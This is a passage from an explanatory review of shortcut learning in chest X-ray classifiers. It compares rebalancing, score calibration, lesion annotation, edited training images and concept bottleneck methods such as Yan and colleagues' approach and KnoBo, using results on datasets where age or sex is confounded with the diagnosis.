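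A model trained on a confounded dataset learns a much stronger age effect than the hospital's patients show. Brown and colleagues therefore call an effect of age a shortcut only if it makes performance less equal between groups without considerably improving it, and they let the user decide how much improvement is considerable. They also measure errors separately among sick and healthy patients, because requiring equal rates of positive calls at every age would penalise a model for reflecting real differences in risk. A model can still give age too much weight relative to direct evidence in the lungs, which they describe as stereotyping.

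This definition is looser than the one used for the reversed tests, under which any reliance on age is a fault. The stricter definition suits a tool meant to report only what the image shows and leave the doctor to account for the patient's age.

### What a few counterexamples change

Brown and colleagues' biased dataset still contained some healthy old patients and some sick young ones. The training sets of the most extreme age datasets, such as NIH-age, contain neither, so most methods for correcting the training lack the examples they need.

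Rebalancing is the easiest method to understand. If a training set has 90 sick and 10 healthy old patients, and 10 sick and 90 healthy young ones, a developer can show the network each patient from the rare groups nine times as often. Every combination of age and diagnosis then counts equally, so age no longer predicts the label. Rebalancing doesn't work if the rare groups are empty, because there are no patients to repeat. Methods that focus training on the group with the highest loss don't work then either, since an empty group has no loss.

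Fish and LISA are general methods for training across groups that have also been tried on confounded X-rays. Fish favours changes to the network on which the gradients of different groups agree. Suppose the groups are old and young patients, and all the old patients are sick and all the young ones healthy. Giving more weight to signs of age raises the old patients' scores and lowers the young patients' scores, which reduces the loss in both groups. The gradients therefore agree, and Fish does not discourage the network from using age. LISA blends pairs of training images, either from patients in different groups with the same diagnosis or from patients in the same group with different diagnoses. Neither kind of pair exists when age and disease coincide completely, so LISA has nothing to blend.

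Even a few healthy old patients in the training data provide the missing evidence, because relying on age increases the loss for them. But ordinary training makes little use of this evidence. In NIH-agemix, 10% of the training patients are counterexamples, yet Yan and colleagues' ordinary network still misclassified most of the cases in the reversed test. The training procedure therefore has to give the rare patients more influence.

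Müller and Berens (2026) show how much this can achieve in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They trained networks to detect effusion using CheXpert images in which the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases. The last column of the table shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the features used for the diagnosis, where guessing gives 50%.

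| Training method | AUROC, no link between sex and disease | AUROC, reversed test | Sex recovered from features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Gradient reversal | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Gradient reversal and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |

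The distance-correlation method splits the features into one part for the disease and one for sex, and penalises any dependence between them. On its own it barely helped. Adding it to rebalancing made sex much harder to recover but raised the reversed AUROC by only 0.01, well within the variation between runs. The rebalanced network still encoded sex but made little use of it, as Brown and colleagues' balanced networks did with age.

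Gradient reversal did worse than plain rebalancing here, and used alone, it got worse once the link between sex and disease exceeded 90%. The networks were small and not pretrained, and the shortcut was sex, so the figures may not apply to age. Still, they show that 5% counterexamples can be enough to recover most of the lost performance.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

A developer can also adjust the network's output without changing the network. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) observe that ordinary training tends to produce probabilities that are correct on average within each group of the training data. If 75% of the training patients with a chest drain have a pneumothorax, but only 25% of those without one do, the presence of a drain alone raises the predicted probability of pneumothorax.

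Their correction converts each score *r* from the prevalence π in the patient's own group to a common prevalence. For a common prevalence of one half, the corrected score is

*r*′ = (*r*/π) / [*r*/π + (1 − *r*)/(1 − π)]

With the prevalences above, the correction lowers the score of a patient with a drain from 0.75 to 0.50 and raises the score of a patient without one from 0.40 to 0.67, so the second patient ranks higher. In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted a separate correction curve for each group on validation images, weighting the images so that sick and healthy patients counted equally.

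On CheXpert, an ordinary DenseNet had an AUROC of 0.995 when drains and pneumothorax occurred together and 0.23 when the link was reversed. After the correction, both were 0.73. The features already contained enough information for a moderately good diagnosis, and much of the near-perfect score had come from the drains. With MedImageInsight, a large pretrained network kept frozen, the correction raised the reversed AUROC from 0.64 to 0.90 and lowered the other from 0.90 to 0.73. The correction probably went too far in that case, because the reversed score ended up higher.

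The test set had only 100 images, and the drain labels came from another, imperfect network. The method also has to know whether each new patient has a drain. That would be easy for age, which hospitals record. But the formula divides by zero when everyone in a group is sick, so the method also needs some healthy patients in every group. The pair also tested a training penalty that keeps average scores equal across groups. In its basic form, the penalty has no effect when a batch of training images lacks one of the groups.

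*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) takes a related approach to differences in performance by age, sex and race. It keeps a network's features and replaces only the final classifier with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Combining this with active learning, which chooses the most useful examples for further training, reduced bias the most across all three attributes. The result held on both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, but it concerns gaps between groups of ordinary patients, which are a milder problem than a reversed link.

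### Showing the network where the disease is

All the methods so far require someone to name the shortcut. Lesion-level annotation avoids this by making the training labels more specific. Radiologists draw a box around each abnormality, and the network learns to locate and classify it.

For *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021) collected 34,501 X-rays covering nine kinds of finding. Two radiologists reviewed each image, and a senior colleague settled disagreements about the boxes marking the findings. The team trained one network, CheXNet, on yes-or-no labels for whole images, and another, CheXDet, on the boxes.

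When trained on at least 40% of the training data, the two networks did about equally well on new images from the same source. On images from outside hospitals, the boxes helped with some findings. For fractures, AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.67 on a set of NIH images and from 0.55 to 0.78 on PadChest. For nodules on PadChest, it rose from 0.66 to 0.78. The two networks did not differ significantly on five of the nine findings in PadChest, including effusion and an enlarged heart.

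Adding 179,919 CheXpert images with ordinary labels made CheXNet worse on four of the nine findings in the original hospital's test set and did not improve its fracture score on the NIH images. CheXDet trained on only a fifth of its data scored 0.74 for fractures on PadChest, far above CheXNet trained on the full set.

Part of CheXDet's advantage may come from differences other than the boxes. Its architecture differed from CheXNet's, and it received images of 768 by 768 pixels rather than 512 by 512, which should help with small findings such as fractures and nodules. Luo and colleagues also believe that CheXDet still used shortcuts to some extent, because it did worse on images from outside hospitals than on images from the same source as its training data. They did not test whether it used age as a shortcut. A box would direct the network away from the shoulders or a marker, but the bone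 inside a box around a fractured rib can still show the patient's age. Drawing the boxes also takes radiologists considerable extra work.

### Training on edited X-rays

If a dataset lacks patients who contradict a false link, a developer can try to generate X-rays of such patients. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) combines an existing chest X-ray generator with an image-editing method. The user supplies a real X-ray and a text prompt, such as one for a lung mass, and the program returns the same chest with the finding added. Two radiologists reviewed 800 edited images and judged about 93% realistic. For the six findings that the team kept for its experiments, the edit succeeded in 89% to 99% of cases.

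The shortcut in this study was the presence of other diseases. Sick patients often have several findings at once, so a network can learn to raise every score when any one of them is present. The researchers added a single finding to X-rays that had none and ran four published models on the edited images. In all four, the scores for the other findings changed. For example, adding fluid in the lungs (oedema) changed the prediction for hernia. In Ark+, the least affected model, an added lung mass raised the other scores by 20 to 58 percentile points. In ElixrB, the scores for pneumonia and oedema rose by 58 to 75 points.

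Some of these increases were justified, because a higher score for an enlarged heart is correct when the editor has enlarged the heart. It enlarged the heart without being instructed to in 92% of the images with added oedema and in 35% to 50% of those with other findings.

The team then trained a model on NIH images and edited versions of them. The table compares its AUROC with that of a public model trained only on real NIH images.

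| Finding | NIH, real only | NIH, with edited | PadChest, real only | PadChest, with edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Oedema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Effusion | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

The gains were mostly smaller at the outside hospital, and the score for masses fell slightly. Models trained on far more real images still did better there. Ark+ had an AUROC of 0.877 for pneumonia on PadChest, compared with 0.675 for the model trained on edited images.

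The retrained model largely stopped raising unrelated scores, but it now tended to score a finding too low when another was present. Each edited image had only one finding added, which introduced a false link between the presence of one finding and the absence of others.

The same approach could in principle produce the missing images of sick young patients and healthy old ones. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, built RadCF, an editor that can change a patient's apparent age or sex, or the direction of the X-ray beam. They report that its images can reveal and reduce shortcut learning in a classifier.

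An edit of this kind must leave the disease unchanged, or the image will carry the wrong label. When RadCF changed the beam direction, a separate classifier detected the new direction in 99.6% of images, but the effusion classifier's output matched the original label in only 72.6%. Some mismatches may be the classifier's mistakes, so it is unclear how often the edit altered the signs of effusion. The editing model must also learn to separate the signs of age from those of disease. If its only training images showed sick old patients and healthy young ones, it could confuse the two, just as the diagnostic network can.

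### When nobody has recorded the attribute

The main objection to correcting the data and the training is that a developer can only balance, reverse or recalibrate an attribute that someone has thought of and recorded. Brown and colleagues list the need for such records as a limitation, as do Cajas and colleagues. Existing records are also unreliable. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) checked the image description field in the files of 22,274 X-rays. Only 56.5% of the entries gave the view, and 2.9% of those would have led a user to label a side view as a frontal one.

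The objection is weaker for age, because the large public collections record it. A visible artefact can sometimes be removed without records. The program by Selby and colleagues erased all text and markers from 88.5% of test images, and another 8.9% had none to erase. A network trained on the cleaned images to recognise frontal views worked well with or without text, while one trained on the originals lost accuracy when the text was removed. The team did not test this on a disease. Signs of age are spread through the bones and soft tissue, so they could not be erased in the same way.

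In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) describe a method that looks for shortcuts nobody has listed. It first searches for images that the network seems to process unusually and shows them to experts. Once the experts recognise an artefact, such as a pacemaker, in a few images, the method finds the direction in the network's features that separates those images from others. It then ranks the whole dataset by how far each image lies in that direction. People check the top of the list and correct the labels, and the method recalculates the direction. Any method that needs a recorded attribute can then use the resulting labels.

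They applied this to four medical tasks, including detecting an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, and report that it identified and reduced the shortcuts in three types of network. The method reduces the amount of labelling needed, but an expert still has to recognise what the unusual images have in common. That is easier when the shared feature is a pacemaker than when it is a gradual change in bone density.

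Removing a known shortcut may also leave others in place. Müller and Berens warn that a network can switch to a second false cue when training suppresses the first. For example, all the sick patients in a dataset with perfectly matched ages can still come from one hospital.

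## The case for classifying through named findings

A developer usually has to know which shortcut to look for before correcting the data or the training. With a concept bottleneck, the developer instead has to list the findings that should count towards the diagnosis. In principle, this keeps everything else out of the diagnosis, including shortcuts that nobody has noticed.

The argument depends on two conditions. Let *c* be the findings a patient really has, *a* the patient's age, *ĉ* the concept scores and *ŷ* the predicted label.

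- The label depends on the image only through the scores, so *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*).
- Among patients with the same findings, the scores do not vary with age, so P(*ĉ* | *c*, *a*) = P(*ĉ* | *c*).

Together these give P(*ŷ* | *c*, *a*) = P(*ŷ* | *c*). A healthy 75-year-old then has the same chance of a COVID-19 label as a healthy 30-year-old, even if every COVID-19 patient in the training set was old. The same reasoning applies to the source hospital or marker style.

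Older patients may still get positive labels more often because they have more findings. This is correct if those findings are signs of the disease, but some findings, such as an enlarged heart, can reflect age itself. If all the sick training patients are old, the final layer can learn a large weight for an enlarged heart. Age then affects the diagnosis even though both conditions hold.

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) shows this problem and a second one in an experiment with coloured digits. The models had to tell odd digits from even ones. All the odd digits were green in training, and all the even ones were green in the test. Colour was one of the concepts, and the ordinary bottlenecks kept using it to predict the answer. The researchers removed that link from their own model, but its detector still performed poorly on images with the colours reversed. Accuracy reached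 about 90% only after they replaced the detector's reading of each digit with the true number.

The detector is therefore the harder part to get right. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that label accurately even though their concept scores do not measure the concepts they are named after. This can happen even when the researcher supplies a correct final layer, and existing training methods often fail to prevent it.

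### Why shared concepts help

Koh and colleagues tested the argument with bird photographs. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a type of place assigned to its species, using a different type for each of the 200 species. For the test they shuffled the places, so a species that had always appeared in a forest might appear in a coffee shop. The ordinary network had been more accurate than the bottlenecks with the original backgrounds, but with the shuffled ones it misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with between 48.2% and 49.6% for the three kinds of bottleneck.

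They attribute the difference to many species sharing each concept. Birds with black wings appear in front of many backgrounds, so a detector for black wings gains little from using the background. They add that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily make a model more robust.

A chest X-ray dataset with two classes may lack this protection. If all the sick patients are old, every sign of disease appears only in old patients, and a detector trained on those images can learn age instead of haze. The detector has to be trained on other images, in which the findings occur at many ages.

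### Signs of disease that no concept names

Keeping out everything except the listed concepts also excludes real signs of the disease that are missing from the list. *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem with a causal diagram that divides the information in an image into three parts. *C* stands for the known concepts, *U* for the unlisted signs of the disease, and *S* for the shortcut. *C* and *U* bear on the diagnosis *Y*. *S* changes only parts of the image that are irrelevant to the diagnosis, but in the training data it is correlated with *C* and possibly with *U*.

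They assume that changing the shortcut *S* leaves *C* unchanged, which corresponds to the condition that the scores do not vary with age. They also assume that *S* adds nothing to the prediction of *Y* once *C* is known.

Their example is a small regression in which *Y* = *C* + *U*, and *S* equals *C* in every training case. Any model of the form

*Ŷ* = (1 − *t*)*C* + *U* + *tS*

fits the training data perfectly, whatever the value of *t*. The solution with the smallest weights has *t* = 0.5. If a reversed test makes *S* equal to −*C*, the two halves cancel and the model predicts *U* alone. A strict bottleneck ignores *S* but never sees *U*.

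Suppose *C* and *U* are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared errors are then as follows.

| Model | Matching test | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| Uses *C*, *U* and *S*, with *t* = 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Strict bottleneck, uses *C* only | 1 | 1 |
| Uses *C* and *U* only | 0 | 0 |

The bottleneck's error is the same on both tests, but it is as large as the shortcut model's error on the reversed test. A bottleneck can therefore have a stable score and still diagnose poorly.

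A medical example of *U* is the saber-sheath trachea, an unusually shaped windpipe that is a sign of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Wang and colleagues say that most clinicians listing signs of this disease would name overinflated lungs and omit the windpipe. A network trained in earlier work had learned to use this sign, but a bottleneck built from the clinicians' list would discard it.

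Wang and colleagues address this by adding a second, restricted route from the image to the label. In one version, they train the bottleneck first, then fit another model to its errors. In the other, they train both routes together with the EYE penalty, which is larger for weights on general image features than for weights on concepts. They set the penalty as high as they can without significantly lowering accuracy on validation images.

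They tested both versions on bird photographs in which the amount of visual noise correlated with the species through the concepts. They trained the concept detector without this shortcut.

| Model | Correct with the shortcut | Correct without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| Strict bottleneck | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Concepts and image, no penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| Bottleneck, then a model of its errors | 75.6% | 76.0% |
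| Concepts and image, EYE penalty | 76.0% | 75.2% |

The strict bottleneck was just as accurate when the shortcut disappeared, but on both tests it was three to four points less accurate than the best models. The restricted second route recovered those points.

In a harder test on chest X-rays, they trained networks to detect oedema using MIMIC-CXR images selected so that being male had a correlation of 0.65 with the disease. When they varied that correlation in the test set from 1 to −1, every method got worse as the correlation approached −1. The EYE version did consistently better than the other models. However, the "concepts" were 2,048 features from a network trained to recognise an enlarged heart, so the test provides little evidence about named findings.

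The version that models the bottleneck's errors can also end up using the shortcut. It fails if *S* is correlated with *U*, because both can then explain those errors. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, found a similar problem with penalties. On artificial data with a linear model, all the penalties they tried worked when the shortcut was correlated only with known concepts. When it was also correlated with unnamed signs, most failed. A penalty that favours models with few non-zero weights made matters worse by shifting all the weight from two unnamed signs to the single shortcut.

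The exception was a penalty based on each feature's estimated causal effect. It worked because Hong and colleagues had set the shortcut's effect close to zero, which requires knowing the shortcut in advance. In a dataset where all the sick patients are old, age is correlated with every sign of disease, named or not. If a developer lets the classifier use unnamed signs in such a dataset, little prevents it from using age too.

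### Bottlenecks without annotated training images

Two general methods build bottlenecks without concept labels for the training images, and each can break one of the conditions.

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) start with a trained network and represent each concept as a direction in its features. They collect 50 pairs of images with and without the concept, often from a different dataset, and fit a flat boundary between the two groups. The concept's direction, *v*, is perpendicular to that boundary. An image with features *h* gets the score ⟨*h*, *v*⟩/‖*v*‖², which measures how far the features extend along *v*, and a weighted sum of the scores for all concepts gives the label. If no example images are available, the text encoder of a vision-language model can turn a phrase into *v*.

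The resulting model can be much less accurate than the original network. On CIFAR-100, a set of everyday photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore offer a hybrid that adds a second prediction made directly from *h*, which raised accuracy to 68.0%. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes a similar variant and notes that it is less faithful to the bottleneck. The label no longer depends on the concept scores alone, so age can influence it without changing any of those scores.

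Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this extra route. They ask the language model GPT-3 for concepts and use CLIP, a general vision-language model, to score every training image against every concept. They then learn weights that turn the features of any chosen network into concept scores, training them so that each concept's scores vary across the images as CLIP's do. They drop concepts whose scores match CLIP's poorly and fit a final layer with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the bottleneck was 72.0% accurate, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network.

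This method is weak on confounded X-rays because it learns its concept scores from the task's own training images. If haze occurs only in old patients in those images, a score that follows age can match the phrase "hazy lungs" almost as well as one that follows haze, and no training image would show the difference.

### The method of Yan and colleagues

Yan and colleagues simplified the design by not training any part of the concept detector on the task's images. They also presented the work as a poster, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Medical Image Classification via Natural Language Concepts*, at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference.

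GPT-4's phrases for COVID-19 include "peripheral ground-glass opacities" and "crazy-paving pattern", which is haze crossed by a network of lines. Its phrases for a normal X-ray include "clear lung fields with no opacities". Yan and colleagues rescale BioViL's average similarity for each phrase to between 0 and 1, then train a weighted sum of these scores for each class and apply softmax.

Suppose an invented X-ray is divided into four regions, whose similarities to "peripheral ground-glass opacities" are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is 0.30. If the rescaling maps −1 to 0 and 1 to 1, the concept score is 0.65. The "Sick" column below lists this score and two others for the same image.

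| Concept | Weight for COVID-19 | Weight for normal | Sick | Healthy | Healthy, with scores shifted by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lung fields | −2 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Peripheral ground-glass opacities | 3 | −1 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Crazy-paving pattern | 1 | −1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Probability of COVID-19 | | | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

For the sick patient, the COVID-19 sum is −2 × 0.40 + 3 × 0.65 + 1 × 0.55 = 1.70, and the sum for normal is 0. Softmax converts these sums to a COVID-19 probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.70), or about 0.85. A healthy patient with the scores in the next column gets a probability of 0.25.

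The last column shows what happens if a patient's old age affects BioViL's scores. A shift of only 0.15 in each score gives a healthy patient a probability of 0.63, and therefore the wrong label, even though the final layer uses only clinical phrases.

Whether BioViL's scores shift in this way depends on how it learned them. Boecking, Usuyama and colleagues trained it on about 146,700 samples from MIMIC-CXR (*Making the Most of Text Semantics to Improve Biomedical Vision–Language Processing*, 2022). BioViL represents each X-ray and each report's summary section as a list of 128 numbers. Training makes an X-ray's list more similar to that of its own report and less similar to those of other patients' reports.

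This training matches whole images to whole summaries, with no annotations marking which part of the image justified which words. Any visible feature that often appears with a phrase can therefore raise that phrase's score. Boecking and colleagues warn that models trained this way can learn to associate chest tubes with mentions of pneumothorax. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested several such models, and all of them detected pneumothorax better in images with chest tubes.

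### Four confounded datasets

Yan and colleagues built four datasets to test their method.

- NIH-gender asks the model to tell atelectasis from effusion. The training patients are men with atelectasis and women with effusion, and the test set has the opposite combinations. It has 3,000 training, 500 validation and 1,000 test images.
- NIH-age asks the model to tell normal X-rays from abnormal ones, meaning those with any of the NIH disease labels, and completely reverses the link with age in the test. It has 4,000 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test images.
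- NIH-agemix, with its 10% of counterexamples in training, has the same sizes and the same kind of test.
- Covid-mix asks the model to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia. The COVID-19 images come from a mixed public collection. The other pneumonia images come from the Guangzhou children in training and from NIH patients in the test. It has 3,700 training, 462 validation and 462 test images.

The table gives the percentage of test images each method classified correctly. Dropout randomly switches off some features during training, which makes a model less likely to depend on just a few of them.

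| Method | NIH-gender | NIH-age | NIH-agemix | Covid-mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 21.7 | 3.3 | 13.8 | 51.7 |
| Fish | 21.7 | 6.0 | 17.0 | 52.2 |
| LISA | 23.0 | 2.3 | 14.2 | 51.3 |
| Linear probe on BioViL's image features | 71.6 | 9.4 | 13.7 | 51.1 |
| The same probe with dropout | 70.2 | 19.0 | 28.6 | 49.6 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 77.4 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 51.1 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 78.9 | 32.9 | 35.8 | 47.4 |
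| Yan and colleagues | 79.6 | 50.7 | 53.4 | 62.4 |

For a fair comparison, they replaced CLIP with BioViL in the two earlier bottleneck methods. Their method scored best on all four datasets. They report an average gain of 19 points over image features, which fits the comparison with the dropout version. The average gain over the plain probe is 25 points.

The post-hoc bottleneck did little better than the plain probe on NIH-age. This may be because the version Yan and colleagues describe includes the extra layer that bypasses the concepts. The label-free bottleneck has no such bypass and did better, but it still misclassified two thirds of the images.

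NIH-gender gives the clearest evidence of real diagnosis after a reversal, because 79.6% accuracy is far above the 50% expected by chance for two classes of equal size. But most of the improvement over the ordinary network came from BioViL's features. A probe on those features without any named findings reached 71.6%, so the named findings added eight points.

### What 50.7% means

On NIH-age, the concepts raised accuracy from 9.4% to 50.7%. The plain probe had labelled almost every patient by age, and the bottleneck relied on age much less.

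But on 1,000 test images, chance alone can move a score by about three points in either direction, so 50.7% is indistinguishable from guessing, and the 53.4% on NIH-agemix is barely better than guessing. The method's answer was therefore about as useful as a guess for healthy old patients and sick young ones.

In the validation images, age and disease go together as they do in training. Yan and colleagues plot accuracy on these images for three methods, including their own, on an axis that runs from about 70% to 100%, so their method seems to have done much better than chance when age and disease pointed to the same answer. Its accuracy fell to about 50% when they pointed to opposite answers, which suggests that signs of age still influenced the label about as strongly as signs of disease.

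The paper's opening figure illustrates a classifier labeling a healthy older patient as having COVID-19, but no experiment in the paper measures how often this happens. The age tests compare normal X-rays with many kinds of abnormal ones, and they compare children and teenagers with people over 70, two groups that differ far more than the adults a hospital would usually need to distinguish.

### Covid-mix and the missing children

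Covid-mix includes COVID-19 cases but combines several possible shortcuts. In training, a network can separate the Guangzhou children from the COVID-19 patients by age, hospital or image quality.

The test replaces the children's images with X-rays from the NIH, but it does not reverse any of these links. Suppose a model has learned to label the Guangzhou images "pneumonia" and everything else "COVID-19". The test set has no Guangzhou images, so the model labels all 462 images COVID-19. It is right for the 231 patients who have COVID-19 and wrong for the 231 who have other pneumonia, so its accuracy is exactly 50%. Most of the methods scored within two points of that.

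The method of Yan and colleagues classified about 288 images correctly (62.4%), compared with 236 for the plain probe. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. If the method classified every COVID-19 patient correctly, it also classified about 57 of the 231 others correctly, or one in four. The paper gives only overall accuracy, so the actual split between missed COVID-19 cases and false positives may be different. The result also cannot show whether the method relied less on age, on the hospital or on something else.

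Another result in the paper makes it doubtful that clinical findings produced the gain. Yan and colleagues repeated the test with CLIP, which was trained on general images and text, in place of BioViL. CLIP handled the medical phrases poorly on the other three datasets, but on Covid-mix it scored 64.9%, slightly more than BioViL.

### Changing the scorer and the phrases

The table compares the three vision-language models with and without concepts. MedCLIP, like BioViL, learned from medical images.

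| Model and input to the final layer | NIH-gender | NIH-age | NIH-agemix | Covid-mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, image features | 21.3 | 4.0 | 14.4 | 49.6 |
| CLIP, concepts | 35.8 | 15.0 | 19.1 | 64.9 |
| MedCLIP, image features | 21.8 | 5.5 | 16.7 | 52.8 |
| MedCLIP, concepts | 42.0 | 20.1 | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| BioViL, image features | 71.6 | 9.4 | 13.7 | 51.1 |
| BioViL, concepts | 79.6 | 50.7 | 53.4 | 62.4 |

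With CLIP and MedCLIP, the bottleneck classified 15.0% and 20.1% of the NIH-age images correctly. Those scores are far below chance, so the models were still diagnosing largely by age, even though the final layer received only scores for clinical phrases. Classifying through named findings therefore helps only if those phrase scores follow the findings more closely than they follow age.

The choice of phrases mattered too. Yan and colleagues compared five lists.

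| Source of the concepts | NIH-gender | NIH-age | NIH-agemix | NIH-CXR, matching test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.6 | 50.7 | 53.4 | 63.3 |
| ChatGPT | 79.4 | 44.9 | 48.4 | 63.2 |
| Radiologists' descriptions | 79.2 | 44.8 | 47.7 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4, with a negation of each phrase added | 79.3 | 41.3 | 46.2 | 62.9 |
| GPT-4, from 100 MIMIC-CXR reports | 78.7 | 38.5 | 44.2 | 62.7 |

The lists differ by less than one point on the matching test and by up to 12 points on NIH-age. A developer who chose a list by ordinary accuracy would therefore learn almost nothing about how well it resists the shortcut. The medical authority of a list's source did not predict its resistance either. Phrases by radiologists, drawn at random from those collected for BioViL's evaluation, did six points worse than GPT-4's, and phrases taken from real reports did worse still. Adding negations lowered performance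 by nine points, although a phrase such as "no pleural effusion" names no new finding. This may be because each extra score gives the final layer another input from which to pick up age.

Some of the phrases describe findings that cannot appear in the images the model was given. In NIH-gender, one of the important positive concepts for effusion was "layering fluid on lateral decubitus films". A lateral decubitus film is taken with the patient lying on one side, and a standard frontal X-ray cannot show fluid layering that way. The phrase may still score higher when there is fluid in the chest, but a high score does not show that the fluid layers on a decubitus film.

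Yan and colleagues also gave GPT-4 deliberately bad prompts for a task with six diseases. Asking for irrelevant radiology descriptors lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 53.0%, and asking for random visual features in a photo lowered it to 56.0%. These losses are substantial, but accuracy should have fallen much further if the scores contained only what the phrases describe. Leakage probably explains why it didn't.

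The method of combining image regions also affected the results. Yan and colleagues tested a small trainable network that looks for patterns in the similarity maps (a convolution) in place of the plain average. It scored 57.5% on NIH-age and 56.6% on NIH-agemix, the only scores in the paper clearly above chance on the age tests, but its score fell to 61.2% on NIH-gender and 50.0% on Covid-mix. They kept the average because it worked well across all the datasets and made the scores easier to interpret. They appear to have chosen it by looking at results on the reversed tests, which a developer facing an unknown shortcut could not do.

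### Accuracy on ordinary datasets

A bottleneck that resisted shortcuts only by discarding most of the useful signal would have little value. Yan and colleagues therefore also tested their method on four datasets whose test data matched the training data. Three of these are Pneumonia, which is the Guangzhou collection; Covid-QU, a COVID-19 collection from Qatar University; and Open-i, from Indiana University.

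| Input to the final layer | NIH-CXR | Covid-QU | Pneumonia | Open-i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioViL, image features | 63.7 | 78.1 | 86.7 | 71.0 |
| BioViL, concepts | 63.3 | 78.0 | 88.5 | 72.8 |
| CLIP, image features | 48.2 | 93.0 | 79.3 | 54.5 |
| MedCLIP, image features | 48.6 | 89.0 | 81.7 | 52.6 |

Compared with using BioViL's own features, using the concepts barely reduced performance and sometimes improved it. The method's mistakes on the pneumonia images came mainly from wrong concept scores. In one case, BioViL gave a normal X-ray a high score for "presence of alveolar consolidation", meaning air spaces filled with fluid or other material.

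On Covid-QU, however, CLIP's image features were 15 points more accurate than the bottleneck, although CLIP had no special medical training. The extra accuracy could come from real signs of COVID-19 that the phrases miss (*U* in the terms of Wang and colleagues) or from differences between the sources of the images (*S*). Accuracy on a matching test does not distinguish between the two.

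## The case for adding medical knowledge to the bottleneck

In Yan and colleagues' method, age can influence both the concept scores and the weights the final layer gives them. Some researchers therefore argue that a bottleneck is not enough by itself. They would use medical knowledge to decide which concepts the model uses, how it detects them, and whether each one counts for or against a diagnosis.

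Pang, Ke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models* that training a bottleneck on data alone can introduce biases, which are most harmful on images from other devices. Using images of blood cells and skin, they trained their models to prioritize the concepts that clinicians prioritize.

The main example for chest X-rays is Knowledge-enhanced Bottlenecks (KnoBo), which Yang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024. In *Training Medical AI with Knowledge, Not Shortcuts* (Scheffler, 2024), Mark Yatskar, one of its developers, explains that doctors spend years with textbooks before their clinical training, whereas a neural network usually gets only labelled images and "will take shortcuts". KnoBo follows the same order as the doctors' training by using medical documents before images.

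### What an untrained network contributes

A *prior* is an assumption built into a model before it learns from any data. Yang and colleagues suspected that standard image networks have useful priors for photographs but not for medical images. To test this, they froze untrained networks with random weights and trained a linear classifier on the networks' features. They compared it with a linear classifier trained on the same number of raw pixel values.

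On five photograph datasets, an untrained vision transformer averaged 30.7% accuracy, compared with 16.0% for pixels. On five X-ray datasets, pixels were more accurate, averaging 53.2%, compared with 50.6% for the transformer and 47.6% for ConvNext, another modern network.

The team concluded that the missing assumptions have to come from somewhere else, and chose medical documents. The experiment supports that choice only loosely, because it tested untrained networks, which aren't used for diagnosis. A poor starting point for X-rays also doesn't explain why a trained network relies more on age than on signs of disease.

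### From PubMed to 150 questions

KnoBo's concepts are yes-or-no questions such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" The team collected them in a loop.

1. A search program looks up the name of a class, such as atelectasis, in 5.5 million articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. It returns the ten best-matching passages.
2. GPT-4 turns those passages into questions. Its instructions require that a chest X-ray alone can answer each question, and they forbid naming the disease.
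3. GPT-4 then checks each question. It must differ from the earlier ones, concern something visible, and have enough positive and negative examples in the MIMIC-CXR reports.
4. The new questions become search terms, and the loop repeats until there are about 200.

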